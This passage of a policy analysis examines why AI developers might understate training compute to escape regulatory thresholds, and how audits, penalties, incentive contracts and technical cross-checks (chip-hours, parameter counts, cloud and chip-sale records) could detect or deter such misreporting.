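Among developers above the threshold, the direction flips at a true forecast of 12.8. At that point, raising the declaration from 10 to 16 increases the refund by €3 million, which is exactly what the duties cost. In general, such a developer understates when

cost of duties > refund rate × (highest acceptable figure − threshold)

Every developer with a true forecast between 8 and 12.8 declares exactly 10. Some overstate to collect a larger refund and others understate to escape the duties, so their filings look the same.

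This example assumes that the declaration permanently determines a developer's duties, even after the regulator has measured actual compute to calculate the refund. If the duties began after that measurement, a low declaration would only delay them. A developer above the threshold would then understate only if the delay was worth more than €1.25 million.

### Pressure to report high figures

Developers describe their models to customers, investors and researchers as well as to regulators, and those three groups reward claims of high capability. Customers want a capable model, investors want a company that leads its field, and researchers want to work at one. A company that tells EU regulators its model is not among the most advanced has to do so while its sales staff tell customers the opposite.

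US securities law forbids materially misleading statements to investors. A contradiction between a company's regulatory filings and its advertising would help a plaintiff who claimed that the company had misled the market, although the law does not require the two to match. Investors may never see the contradiction because the European Commission keeps filings confidential, but the Commission can compare the filings with the advertising.

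The need to advertise to customers discourages developers from understating some capabilities more than others. Customers pay for skill at coding or research, and few ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can therefore advertise its model's general ability and give regulators a low estimate of a dangerous capability without contradicting itself. The restraint is stronger where useful and dangerous skills overlap, as they do in computer security.

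Commercial pressure can favor either high or low compute figures. Some companies advertise the size of their training runs, and Epoch AI based its Grok estimates partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Other companies advertise how little compute they used. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40 percent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch's estimate of GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. Epoch listed the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ anyway, because it outperformed a predecessor that had reportedly used that much compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention in early 2025 partly for its low training costs, and its rise led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A developer that wants to look efficient has a commercial reason to publish a low figure whether or not any law applies.

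### Looking for figures just below a threshold

If threshold duties lead developers to report low figures, those figures should cluster just below the threshold and be scarce just above it. A cluster would not by itself show dishonesty, because avoidance produces one too. Researchers would need verified compute alongside the reported figures:

| Behaviour | Reported figures | Verified compute |
|---|---|---|
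| Understatement | Cluster just below the threshold | Spread smoothly across it |
| Avoidance | Cluster just below the threshold | Clusters there too |
| Silence | Missing just above the threshold | Spread smoothly across it |
| More efficient training | Lower in general, with no special cluster | The same |

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit to operate. When the rule became clearer and easier to measure, the share of firms that appeared to be just inside the limit rose from 28 to 40 percent, but the share that really were rose only from 37 to 41 percent. Much of the apparent increase therefore came from better measurement. The simulation used invented costs and rewards, so its percentages do not predict how real developers behave.

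Current data could not support such a test. Developers below 10²⁵ FLOP do not have to notify the European Commission, so the notifications omit the figures that should cluster just below that threshold. Public estimates are too imprecise to replace them. With an error factor of 2.2, a model that used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵.

The number of models is also small. Suppose 14 models fall close to the threshold and honest figures would be equally likely to land on either side. If three of the seven developers just above the threshold moved their figures below it, the split would be ten to four. Chance alone would put ten or more below about 9 percent of the time. With 140 models, a split of 100 to 40 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above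 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, but many of these will be too far above the threshold to help. There are even fewer models to study at the states' threshold, since outside analysts put only a few above 10²⁶ in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

No published study appears to have tested for clustering below an AI compute threshold, so the prediction rests on developers' incentives, without direct evidence that they have acted on them.

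A regulator with access to developers' records could run a sharper test by comparing reporting errors in two groups of models, one with verified compute slightly above a threshold and the other with compute several times higher. Honest counting mistakes should affect both groups in much the same way. If reported figures fell well short of verified ones only in the group near the threshold, the threshold would be the likely cause. A change in the EU threshold would provide a further check, because any cluster caused by the old threshold should fade among new models and another should form below the new one.

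## Audits, penalties and payment schemes that make honest reports pay

A regulator can check reports and punish the false ones, or it can arrange payments so that a firm earns the most by reporting truthfully. Governments have used both approaches outside AI, and their experience shows where each tends to fail.

### What it takes to deter a false figure

A false figure does not pay, on average, when

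chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer understates its compute, releases a model two months early and earns an extra $10 million, which it keeps even if the regulator later finds out. A $1 million fine, the cap for a first violation in New York and Illinois, could not deter this developer even if detection were certain, because it would still gain $9 million. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of up to 3 percent of it, or $1.5 billion. If it expected the full fine, any chance of detection above about 0.7 percent would deter it.

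This condition is harder to meet than the one for escaping duties, where a developer that got caught also had to carry out the duties in full. A regulator can cancel the savings from skipped safety tests by ordering the developer to run them, but it can't order the developer to undo two months of sales.

The chance of detection depends on how often officials check filings and how often a check catches a false figure. If they examine one filing in ten and recognise half of the false figures in those filings, the chance is 5 percent. The penalty then has to exceed $200 million, or 20 times the gain in the example. If they recognised 90 percent of false figures, about $111 million would be enough.

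Raising the fine costs a regulator less than hiring inspectors, but very large fines have drawbacks. A small developer may be unable to pay, like the bidders without assets in Ganuza and colleagues' model. Officials may also fine honest developers by mistake. If they wrongly judged 2 percent of honest filings to be false and imposed the $1.5 billion fine each time, an honest developer would expect to lose $30 million, three times the gain the fine was meant to remove.

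A lower fine for firms that correct their own filings can save on inspections. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) summarises the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell's argument that an offender may prefer a certain, smaller punishment to the risk of a larger one. A developer that has filed a false figure and faces a 5 percent chance of a $300 million fine expects to lose $15 million, so it would do better to come forward and pay $14 million. The reduced fine must stay above the $10 million gained from the false filing, or developers could profit by filing falsely and confessing later.

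### Why costly audits leave some misreporting

The deterrence condition treats the chance of an audit as fixed, but officials decide whether an audit is worth its cost. West (1992) models this decision in *Essays on Asymmetric Information in Government Contracting*. A contractor finishes a job and privately learns whether its cost was high or low. The buyer reimburses part of the cost, so a low-cost contractor gains by claiming its cost was high. This lie is an overstatement, but the same reasoning applies to any report that is costly to check.

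West proves that contractors in this model cannot all stay honest. If they all told the truth, the buyer would have no reason to pay for audits, and without audits a low-cost contractor would gain by lying.

Suppose that half of all jobs cost 120 and half cost 100, and that the contractor's share is 20 percent. A false claim of 120 then brings the contractor an extra 16. An audit costs the buyer 2, and a contractor caught lying loses the extra payment and future business worth 48. West's formulas give the following result:

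- Low-cost contractors lie one time in seven. One in eight claims of 120 is then false, so an audit recovers 2 on average, which is exactly what it costs.
- The buyer audits one in four claims of 120. A liar then gains 16 three times out of four and loses 48 the fourth time, which averages zero.

Doubling the loss of future business to 96 would not make contractors more honest. They would still lie one time in seven, and the buyer would audit one claim in seven instead of one in four. Cutting the cost of an audit from 2 to 1 would reduce lying by low-cost contractors to one time in 15. If an audit cost more than 8, the buyer would never audit, every low-cost contractor would claim 120, and the buyer would learn nothing from the reports.

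Heavy fines therefore accomplish less than the deterrence condition suggests when officials can choose case by case whether to audit. West contrasts this with an earlier model by Baron and Besanko, in which the regulator commits to an audit policy in advance and firms report truthfully. In the example, a binding promise to audit slightly more than a quarter of the high claims would stop the lying. But the promise would be hard to keep, because the audits would then find only honest reports, and an agency short of money would be tempted to drop them. A law that fixed the number of random checks and funded them would make the promise more credible.

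Low figures and missing reports are the suspicious cases in AI filings. A regulator can randomly sample the reports it receives, but to check developers that filed nothing, it first needs a list of companies that might have crossed the threshold.

Procurement also has a safeguard that AI regulation lacks. West shows that if bidders expect to get away with inflating their costs later, competition makes them lower their bids by the amount they expect to gain. The lower price offsets what the buyer later overpays. A regulator receives no bids, so the public gets no such compensation when a developer escapes a safety duty.

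### Menus that reward an accurate forecast

A buyer can also offer a menu of contracts and let the firm choose. Each contract has its own target cost, contractor's share and target fee, and the fee replaces the profit rate times the target in the profit formula:

profit = fee + share × (target − actual cost)

The fee must fall by the firm's share for each extra dollar of target to cancel the firm's usual gain from raising the target. If the share were the same for every target, every choice would then pay the firm the same, so the share must also fall as the target rises, as it does in Laffont and Tirole's auction. The falling share discourages false high targets as well as false low ones, because a firm that overstates its cost keeps only a small share of its underrun.

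Here is a menu of three contracts that meets both conditions:

| Target | Share | Fee | Profit if the work costs 80 | Profit if it costs 100 | Profit if it costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.5 | 19 | **19** | 9 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 10 | 18 | **10** | 2 |
| 120 | 0.3 | 3 | 15 | 9 | **3** |

A firm with a cost of 100 earns 10 if it declares 100 and 9 if it declares 80 or 120. Firms with costs of 80 and 120 also earn the most by declaring their true costs. From each target to the next higher one, the fee falls by the difference between the targets times the average of their shares. From 80 to 100, it falls by 20 × 0.45 = 9.

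The buyer has to pay extra to get honest reports. The firm with a cost of 80 earns 19, while the firm with a cost of 120 earns 3. If the lower-cost firm earned less than 18 by declaring 80, it would declare 100 instead. The menu assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit. A cautious firm with an expected cost of 100 might declare 120, giving up 1 on average to bear 30 percent of any cost surprise instead of 40 percent.

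### Two proposals for defence contracts

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have designed menus like this for defence contracts. Coughlan and Gates (2009), in *Innovations in Defense Acquisition*, describe a spreadsheet tool for negotiating with a single contractor. Their example has 15 targets, from $2.6 million to $5.4 million, with shares falling from 60 to 25 percent. A contractor that expects to spend $4 million earns $772,500 if it declares that figure and $710,000 if it declares either $3 million or $5 million.

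A smaller lie, such as declaring $3.8 million or $4.2 million, would reduce the contractor's profit by only $2,500. Fees can also be very large. At the lowest target, the fee is $1.49 million, or 57 percent of the cost, which officials would struggle to defend in public. Coughlan and Gates note that the theory sets no upper limit on the fee, so their tool narrows the range of targets to fit the budget.

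*An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) recommends a scheme that Wang and San Miguel proposed in 2013. Officials choose a constant, N. The fee is N divided by the target, and the share is N divided by the square of the target. If N is 1,000, a target of 100 gives a fee of 10 and a share of 10 percent, while a target of 85 gives a fee of 11.76 and a share of 13.8 percent.

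A contractor that expects a cost of 100 earns 10 by declaring 100 and 9.69 by declaring 85. That 3 percent loss is enough to deter a contractor from understating its cost when it negotiates alone, but not when it faces rivals. If declaring 85 raised its chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, its expected profit would rise from 5 to 5.04. A menu can therefore correct the tendency to overstate costs in a negotiation and still leave competing bidders with good reason to understate them.

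Miller and Clift also suggest that officials revise N after seeing the contractor's proposal, which could bring the padding back at an earlier stage. N depends on the expected cost and a profit rate, so at a 10 percent profit rate, a contractor that persuaded officials to expect a cost of 110 instead of 100 would raise N to 1,100. It could then declare its true cost of 100 and collect a fee of 11 instead of 10. The scheme is still a proposal. Miller and Clift's list of tasks for later research includes trying it on a real programme and finding out whether contractors choose as the theory predicts.

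### Why a fine for missing the forecast backfires

A simpler scheme penalises any gap between the forecast and the outcome. Miller and Clift analyse a version in which the buyer reimburses the contractor's cost and pays a bonus of 20, minus half the square of the gap. A contractor that forecasts 100 and spends 100 earns 20. If it then finds a cheaper method and spends 94, it earns 2, and if it spends 90, it loses 30.

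The contractor has a strong incentive to forecast accurately, but it can also match its forecast by spending more than it needs to. If it forecasts a cost of 100 but could finish at 94, it earns 18 more by wasting 6. Miller and Clift conclude that the penalty "encourages shirking". A menu avoids this because the firm always keeps part of any saving, whichever target it chose.

The same flaw would affect AI forecasts. If a regulator fined developers for any gap between forecast and actual compute, a developer that had forecast 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP but was satisfied with its model at 1.7 × 10²⁵ would have a reason to keep training. The extra training would waste electricity and might produce a more capable model than the developer had wanted.

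Capability forecasts are even easier to fulfil. A developer that had predicted a low score could get one by testing the model with weak elicitation, and the forecast would then match the result even though both were too low.

### Ofgem's information quality incentive

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a menu to regulate local electricity networks. The companies that run them are regional monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they can charge, but they know more than Ofgem about what their networks will cost. Under this menu, called the information quality incentive, Ofgem compared each company's cost forecast with its own estimate. The further the forecast was above the estimate, the smaller the company's share of any saving and the less favourable its upfront reward or penalty.

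Ofgem used the scheme in the price controls that ran from April 2015 to March 2023 and covered 14 networks. According to FTI Consulting, Ofgem set allowed costs by giving its own estimate a weight of 75 percent and the company's forecast a weight of 25 percent. If Ofgem estimated £100 million and a company forecast £120 million, the company was allowed £105 million. Each extra pound in the forecast added 25 pence to the allowance. If the company's share of any difference between allowed and actual costs was 50 percent, those 25 pence raised its profit by 12.5 pence, which the rest of the scheme had to offset.

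Setting Ofgem's side of the comparison was a problem because companies could influence it. Utility Week reports that companies whose first plans were good enough for early approval could keep more of their savings. The others had to submit new plans, which Ofgem combined with its own estimates to set the benchmark, giving its own estimates more weight.

Ofgem (2018) considered making the scheme simpler and less sensitive to the companies' forecasts. It would have dropped the 75/25 rule, published the full table of rewards in advance and increased the rewards and penalties that depended on accuracy. Publishing the table in advance matters because a firm cannot tell which forecast pays best until it knows the terms.

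A scheme designed to stop firms from padding their forecasts can make them understate instead if it rewards low forecasts too generously. NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of Frontier on IQI* (2008) discusses a proposal by another consultancy, Frontier Economics, to reward lower forecasts of capital spending more strongly. In the three-contract menu, if the fee for a target of 80 rose from 19 to 21, a firm with a cost of 100 would earn 11 by declaring 80 and 10 by declaring its true cost.

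British Gas, which buys services from the network companies, appealed against Ofgem's adjustment to the upfront rewards and penalties. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the competition authority partly upheld the appeal and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4 percent. For the next price control, Ofgem proposed instead that the company's share depend on how confident Ofgem was in the cost estimates, and that a separate incentive reward ambitious, high-quality plans (Oxera, 2020).

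It is hard to judge how honest the scheme made companies' forecasts, because Ofgem could see what each company forecast and spent, but not what the company had privately expected to spend.

### Could a menu work for training compute?

A menu needs both a payment that depends on the declared figure and a reliable measurement of the final figure. The AI Act and the state laws provide neither. A regulator that could measure final compute reliably could base a developer's duties on that measurement without a menu. A menu would be useful mainly for forecasts the regulator needs before training starts, for instance to plan how many models it will have to examine.

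A threshold would also weaken the menu, especially for developers just above it, because escaping the threshold brings a lump-sum gain while the menu penalises small misstatements only lightly. In the three-contract menu, a firm with a cost of 100 loses only 1 by declaring 80, so it would declare 80 if that also exempted it from duties that cost 3. The regulator could remove this incentive by paying 3 towards the duties of every firm that declared 100 or more, which in practice would mean paying for the safety evaluations itself.

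### Banks that report their own risk

Banks offer some of the best evidence on how firms report technical figures to a regulator. Large banks use their own models to calculate the "value at risk" of their trading, a loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply this figure to set the capital each bank must hold, so a lower figure saves the bank money. They also count "exceptions", the days on which losses exceed the reported figure. Too many suggest that the bank has been reporting too little risk.

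Begley and colleagues studied 497 quarterly observations of large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the rate varied widely, from 0.09 per quarter in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, during the financial crisis.

Banks had the most exceptions when they stood to gain the most from reporting a low figure. After a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks at once. The effect was stronger when trading made up more of a bank's business and when its share price had recently done badly, which makes new capital harder to raise.

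Bad models could explain part of this, if the banks that lost capital in the crisis were also the ones whose models failed. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold of five exceptions in a year, at which a bank faces closer supervision and a higher capital multiplier. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but once it has five, much of the penalty already applies. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Their models may have been slightly worse, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

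The penalty was also weak compared with the gain. The multiplier started at 3 and could rise to at most 4. A bank with a true value at risk of $100 million should have held $300 million in capital. If it reported $70 million, it had to hold only $210 million at first and $280 million at the highest multiplier. The multiplier alone could not remove the gain to a bank from understating its risk by more than 25 percent, although closer supervision was a further deterrent. The penalty also came later, when the bank might find it easier to raise money.

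This evidence strengthens the case that sophisticated firms bias technical figures when they have enough to gain. It suggests that AI regulators should concentrate their checks on developers with the most at stake, such as those whose forecasts fall just below a threshold. It also suggests limiting developers' choice of method. When banks were short of capital, the risk they reported followed past market swings less closely, which is consistent with their choosing convenient assumptions. Developers can make similar choices when they estimate compute, for example in the fraction of peak speed they assume their chips achieved. A regulator could require developers to use the same method for every model and explain any change.

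The bank results do not indicate how many developers would understate compute, or by how much. Market results provide a check on a bank's risk figure every trading day, but there is no similar check on a compute figure. A bank short of capital also gains from every dollar it cuts from its reported risk, while a developer gains only if its reported figure falls below a threshold.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

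Outside auditors could check more filings than a small public agency, but a firm that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state regulator.

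The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

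The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half the plants for a new system:

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the work |
| Repeat measurements | Very little oversight | Unannounced, for a random 20 percent of readings |
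| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate reports, from the second year |

Under the existing system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, while independent measurements at the same plants were typically higher. The same pattern near an AI compute threshold would point to understatement. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

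Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

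The repeat measurements also avoided the problem in West's model. The 20 percent rate was fixed in advance and publicly known, so the checks did not depend on officials judging each one worth its cost. At that rate, an auditor has reason to report honestly if it would lose more than five times as much from being caught as it gains from a false report.

In the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, each company chooses its own auditor. The Gujarat results suggest a different arrangement, in which the state assigns auditors, pays them from a fee charged to all large developers and has a second team repeat some of their work.

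Such audits would be harder to do for AI than for pollution. A technician can take another reading from a chimney within weeks, but repeating a training run is expensive, so a second team would have to work from the developer's records or run new tests on the model. There are also few large developers and few people qualified to audit them. An auditor might hope to work for one of these companies later, even if the company did not pay for the audit. Random assignment would also expose a developer's trade secrets to outsiders it had not chosen.

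Gujarat's audit rules also had a threshold, which exempted, for example, some dye manufacturers that discharged less than 25,000 litres of wastewater a day. The experiment included only plants already subject to audit, so the results do not show whether other plants understated their discharge to stay exempt. Similarly, assigning auditors to AI developers above a compute threshold would not catch those that wrongly place themselves below it.

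## Checking reported compute

An auditor can calculate a model's training compute from the chips used to train it and, separately, from the model itself. The two calculations use different records, so a developer that understates one result has to explain why it differs from the other.

### Two calculations of the same run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of it on average, a fraction known as utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hardware calculation gives

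10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has 260 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The calculation from the model gives

6 × 2.6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 2 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to Epoch AI. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

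If the developer reported less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, at least one input to each calculation would have to be false. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | True value | Value that would give 10²⁵ | Records that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 12.9% | Logs of how many tokens the chips processed per second |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 29 days | Cloud bills and the dates on saved copies of the model |
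| Number of chips | 10,000 | 3,200 | Purchase or rental records, or a count at the site |
| Parameters | 260 billion | 83 billion | The size of the model file, about 520 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 6.4 trillion | Training logs and the inventory of the dataset |

A developer could falsely claim a 29-day run and 6.4 trillion tokens, and the two calculations would agree. But to go undetected, the false claims would also have to match several sets of records, some of which belong to other companies, such as the cloud provider.

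Utilisation is harder to check from outside because it doesn't appear on any bill or invoice. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, which for this run would mean 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A claim of 13 percent is possible if the chips often broke down or waited for data, but the developer's logs would show whether this is true. To train on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days, each chip had to process about 257 tokens per second, whereas at 13 percent utilisation it would have processed about 83.

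The cross-check can also catch honest mistakes. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model with 1 billion parameters, using the reported chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. By the other formula, that compute would correspond to about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest token count on the Commission's list. The chips probably ran at well below 50 percent utilisation, or they did work that the formula does not cover.

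Small gaps between the two results are normal. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses, and in one Epoch AI example, not knowing the format could change the estimate by a factor of four. In models where each token passes through only part of the network, the auditor should count only the parameters in that part. The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the input, though this is usually negligible for large models.

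### What should count

A developer can honestly report 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Recomputed operations may account for the largest part of the gap. A chip normally stores intermediate results that it needs again when it adjusts the model's parameters. To save memory, the developer can have the chip discard these results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the number of operations per parameter and token from about six to about eight, a third more, and produces the same model.

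The Commission lets developers leave recomputed operations out of the compute they report. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that these operations should be counted. The example below counts compute both ways for the same chips. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

| Activity | Compute (× 10²⁴ FLOP) | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
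|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10.0 | Count | Count |
| Recomputed operations | 3.3 | Leave out | Count |
| Failed runs with discarded results | 0.9 | Leave out | Count |
| Training a reward model | 0.4 | Leave out | Count |
| Safety tests | 0.4 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Total to report | 15.0 performed | 10.0 | 14.6 |

Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the compute used in producing the final model, because developers could relabel other work to fit any exemption. They would still exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the count does not discourage safety testing, but developers would have to justify each exempted item in a form an auditor could check.

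There is also a good argument for the Commission's narrower count, since regulators use compute as a rough guide to capability and recomputation adds none. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models and report figures a third apart because one had less memory. The broader count is easier to audit because it is closer to what chip records show, which leaves fewer exemptions to examine.

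Failed runs also make reported compute hard to check. Suppose a run breaks down after 40 days and the developer restarts it from a copy saved on day 35. The first 35 days of work contributed to the final model and should count under the Commission's general rule, but the developer could reasonably leave out the last five days because none of that work was kept. From chip records alone, a regulator could tell only that the chips ran for all 40 days.

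A developer can easily undercount the compute used for reinforcement learning, even if it means to include it. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the better ones. Suppose the 260-billion-parameter model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best quarter. Generating the attempts takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter and token, and the training takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the tokens used in training would report less than half of the total. The Commission's rule for private synthetic data includes discarded samples, and its wording suggests that discarded reinforcement learning attempts count too.

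Rules elsewhere have been less specific. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the 2023 US executive order on AI did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that researchers still disagree about whether a threshold should cover only the main training run or also later training and the compute a model uses to answer.

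Distillation produces the widest gaps between reported and total compute. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model it partly learned from. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the compute used to train such teacher models, but the final version exempts it.

Casper and colleagues also propose a way to stop developers from lowering their totals by publishing their own synthetic data. They would generally exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released shortly before starting work on the model, for example within six months.

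The most useful proposal for an auditor is an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe what it did, show the calculation, and give its reasons for any estimate or exemption. An auditor who finds 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the chip records of a run declared at 1.0 × 10²⁵ could then go through the report line by line to account for the missing 5 × 10²⁴. If recomputation accounts for 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the training code confirms it, that part of the gap comes from a choice about what to count. If the developer cannot explain the rest, understatement becomes a more likely explanation. Itemised reports require more paperwork, and a leak would expose more sensitive information.

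### Six checks and what they can confirm

Several reviews assess how an outsider could verify compute. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked what rival governments would need in order to check each other. The table lists six checks, starting with the least intrusive:

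| Check | Claim it can confirm | Access it needs | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates | The figure is roughly the right size | Public information | Yes, but with large errors |
| Cloud and chip-sale records | How many chips a developer had, and for how long | Records of cloud providers and sellers | Yes, but with gaps |
| Site inspection | Which chips are at a site | Entry to the data centre | Yes |
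| Accounting for all chip use | Too few chip-hours are left for another large run | Logs of every job, and a way to verify them | Partly |
| Partial re-running | The declared work produced the model | Saved copies of the model, the code, the data and a secure computer | Only in simple forms |
| Hardware-based reporting | How many operations the chips performed | Secure chips or attached devices | Not reliably |

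A regulator checking a company has an easier task than a government checking a rival, because it can demand records and punish a refusal. Scher and Thiergart also stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Checks that are too weak for a treaty, according to the reviews, may therefore be good enough for a regulator.

### Outside estimates and business records

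Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three levels of confidence. It expects 90 percent of the true values to fall within a factor of 3 of its most confident estimates, a factor of 10 of the middle group, and a factor of about 31 of the most speculative, which include its estimate for GPT-4.

Suppose Epoch AI correctly estimated the example run at 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the most confident group, the range would start at about 1.0 × 10²⁵, so a filing of 9 × 10²⁴ would look doubtful but would be only slightly below it. In the middle group, the range would start at 3.1 × 10²⁴, and the same filing would be well inside it. An outside estimate needs no cooperation from the developer and can give a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it cannot settle a dispute near a threshold.

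An auditor also has to put both figures on the same basis. For example, Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from the rest of training, while the Commission includes it in the total.

Cloud records are more precise. For billing, providers already record how many chips a customer rents, what type, and for how long. Ansari rates using these records for monitoring as possible now. The example run would appear as 21.6 million chip-hours, while a 29-day run on the same chips would appear as about 7 million, a difference too large to plausibly be a rounding error.

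A provider could also warn a regulator before a customer reaches a threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, each chip-hour in the example yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a customer needs about 6.9 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider could send a first notice when the customer has used half that many chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data. Ansari describes a proposal of this kind by Egan and Heim.

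Billing records do not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. Software can often distinguish the two from patterns of power and network use. In one test that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested how well it performs when a customer tries to disguise the workload. Each cloud provider also has data only on its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bills.

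Chip-sale records can fill part of that gap. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Some chips also drop out of official records after the first sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) quotes an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Partly in response to smuggling, Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas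 now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Nvidia's location tracking would be of limited help to regulators. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has given no start date, and the tracking can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. Even an exact location would not show what the chip computed.

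### Inspection and accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and note their type. If they also install cameras, they can later confirm that the chips have stayed there. Ansari agrees with Scher and Thiergart that no technical obstacle prevents this. Inspections take a lot of staff time, though, and a single visit shows only what is there on the day. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips in June could not tell from the racks whether all of them had been used on one model in February.

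Officials would learn more by examining the computers than by visiting the building. The European Commission can already request access that would let an official read the parameter count directly from the model and compare the training logs with the filing. Most of the records in the worked example are of this kind, so the Commission could check a declared training run today if it had enough skilled staff.

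Compute accounting covers all chip use, not just a single run. Scher and Thiergart describe it in three steps. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, a verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a large undeclared run.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips of the same type as in the example. Over 90 days, they provide 43.2 million chip-hours:

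| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Compute at 40% utilisation (× 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users | 30.0 | 43.2 |
| One declared training run | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Other logged work | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Not explained | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The accounts rule out a separate run above 10²⁵ FLOP at this site in this period, because the 2.7 million unexplained chip-hours are too few for one. But the developer could still have understated the declared run. If the unexplained work belonged to the same model, that model's true total would be 13.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out a total above the threshold, the operator would have to account for all but about 0.44 million chip-hours, or 1 percent of the site's total. Accounts that are precise enough to reveal a large secret run may therefore be far too imprecise to check a developer that reports a figure just below the threshold.

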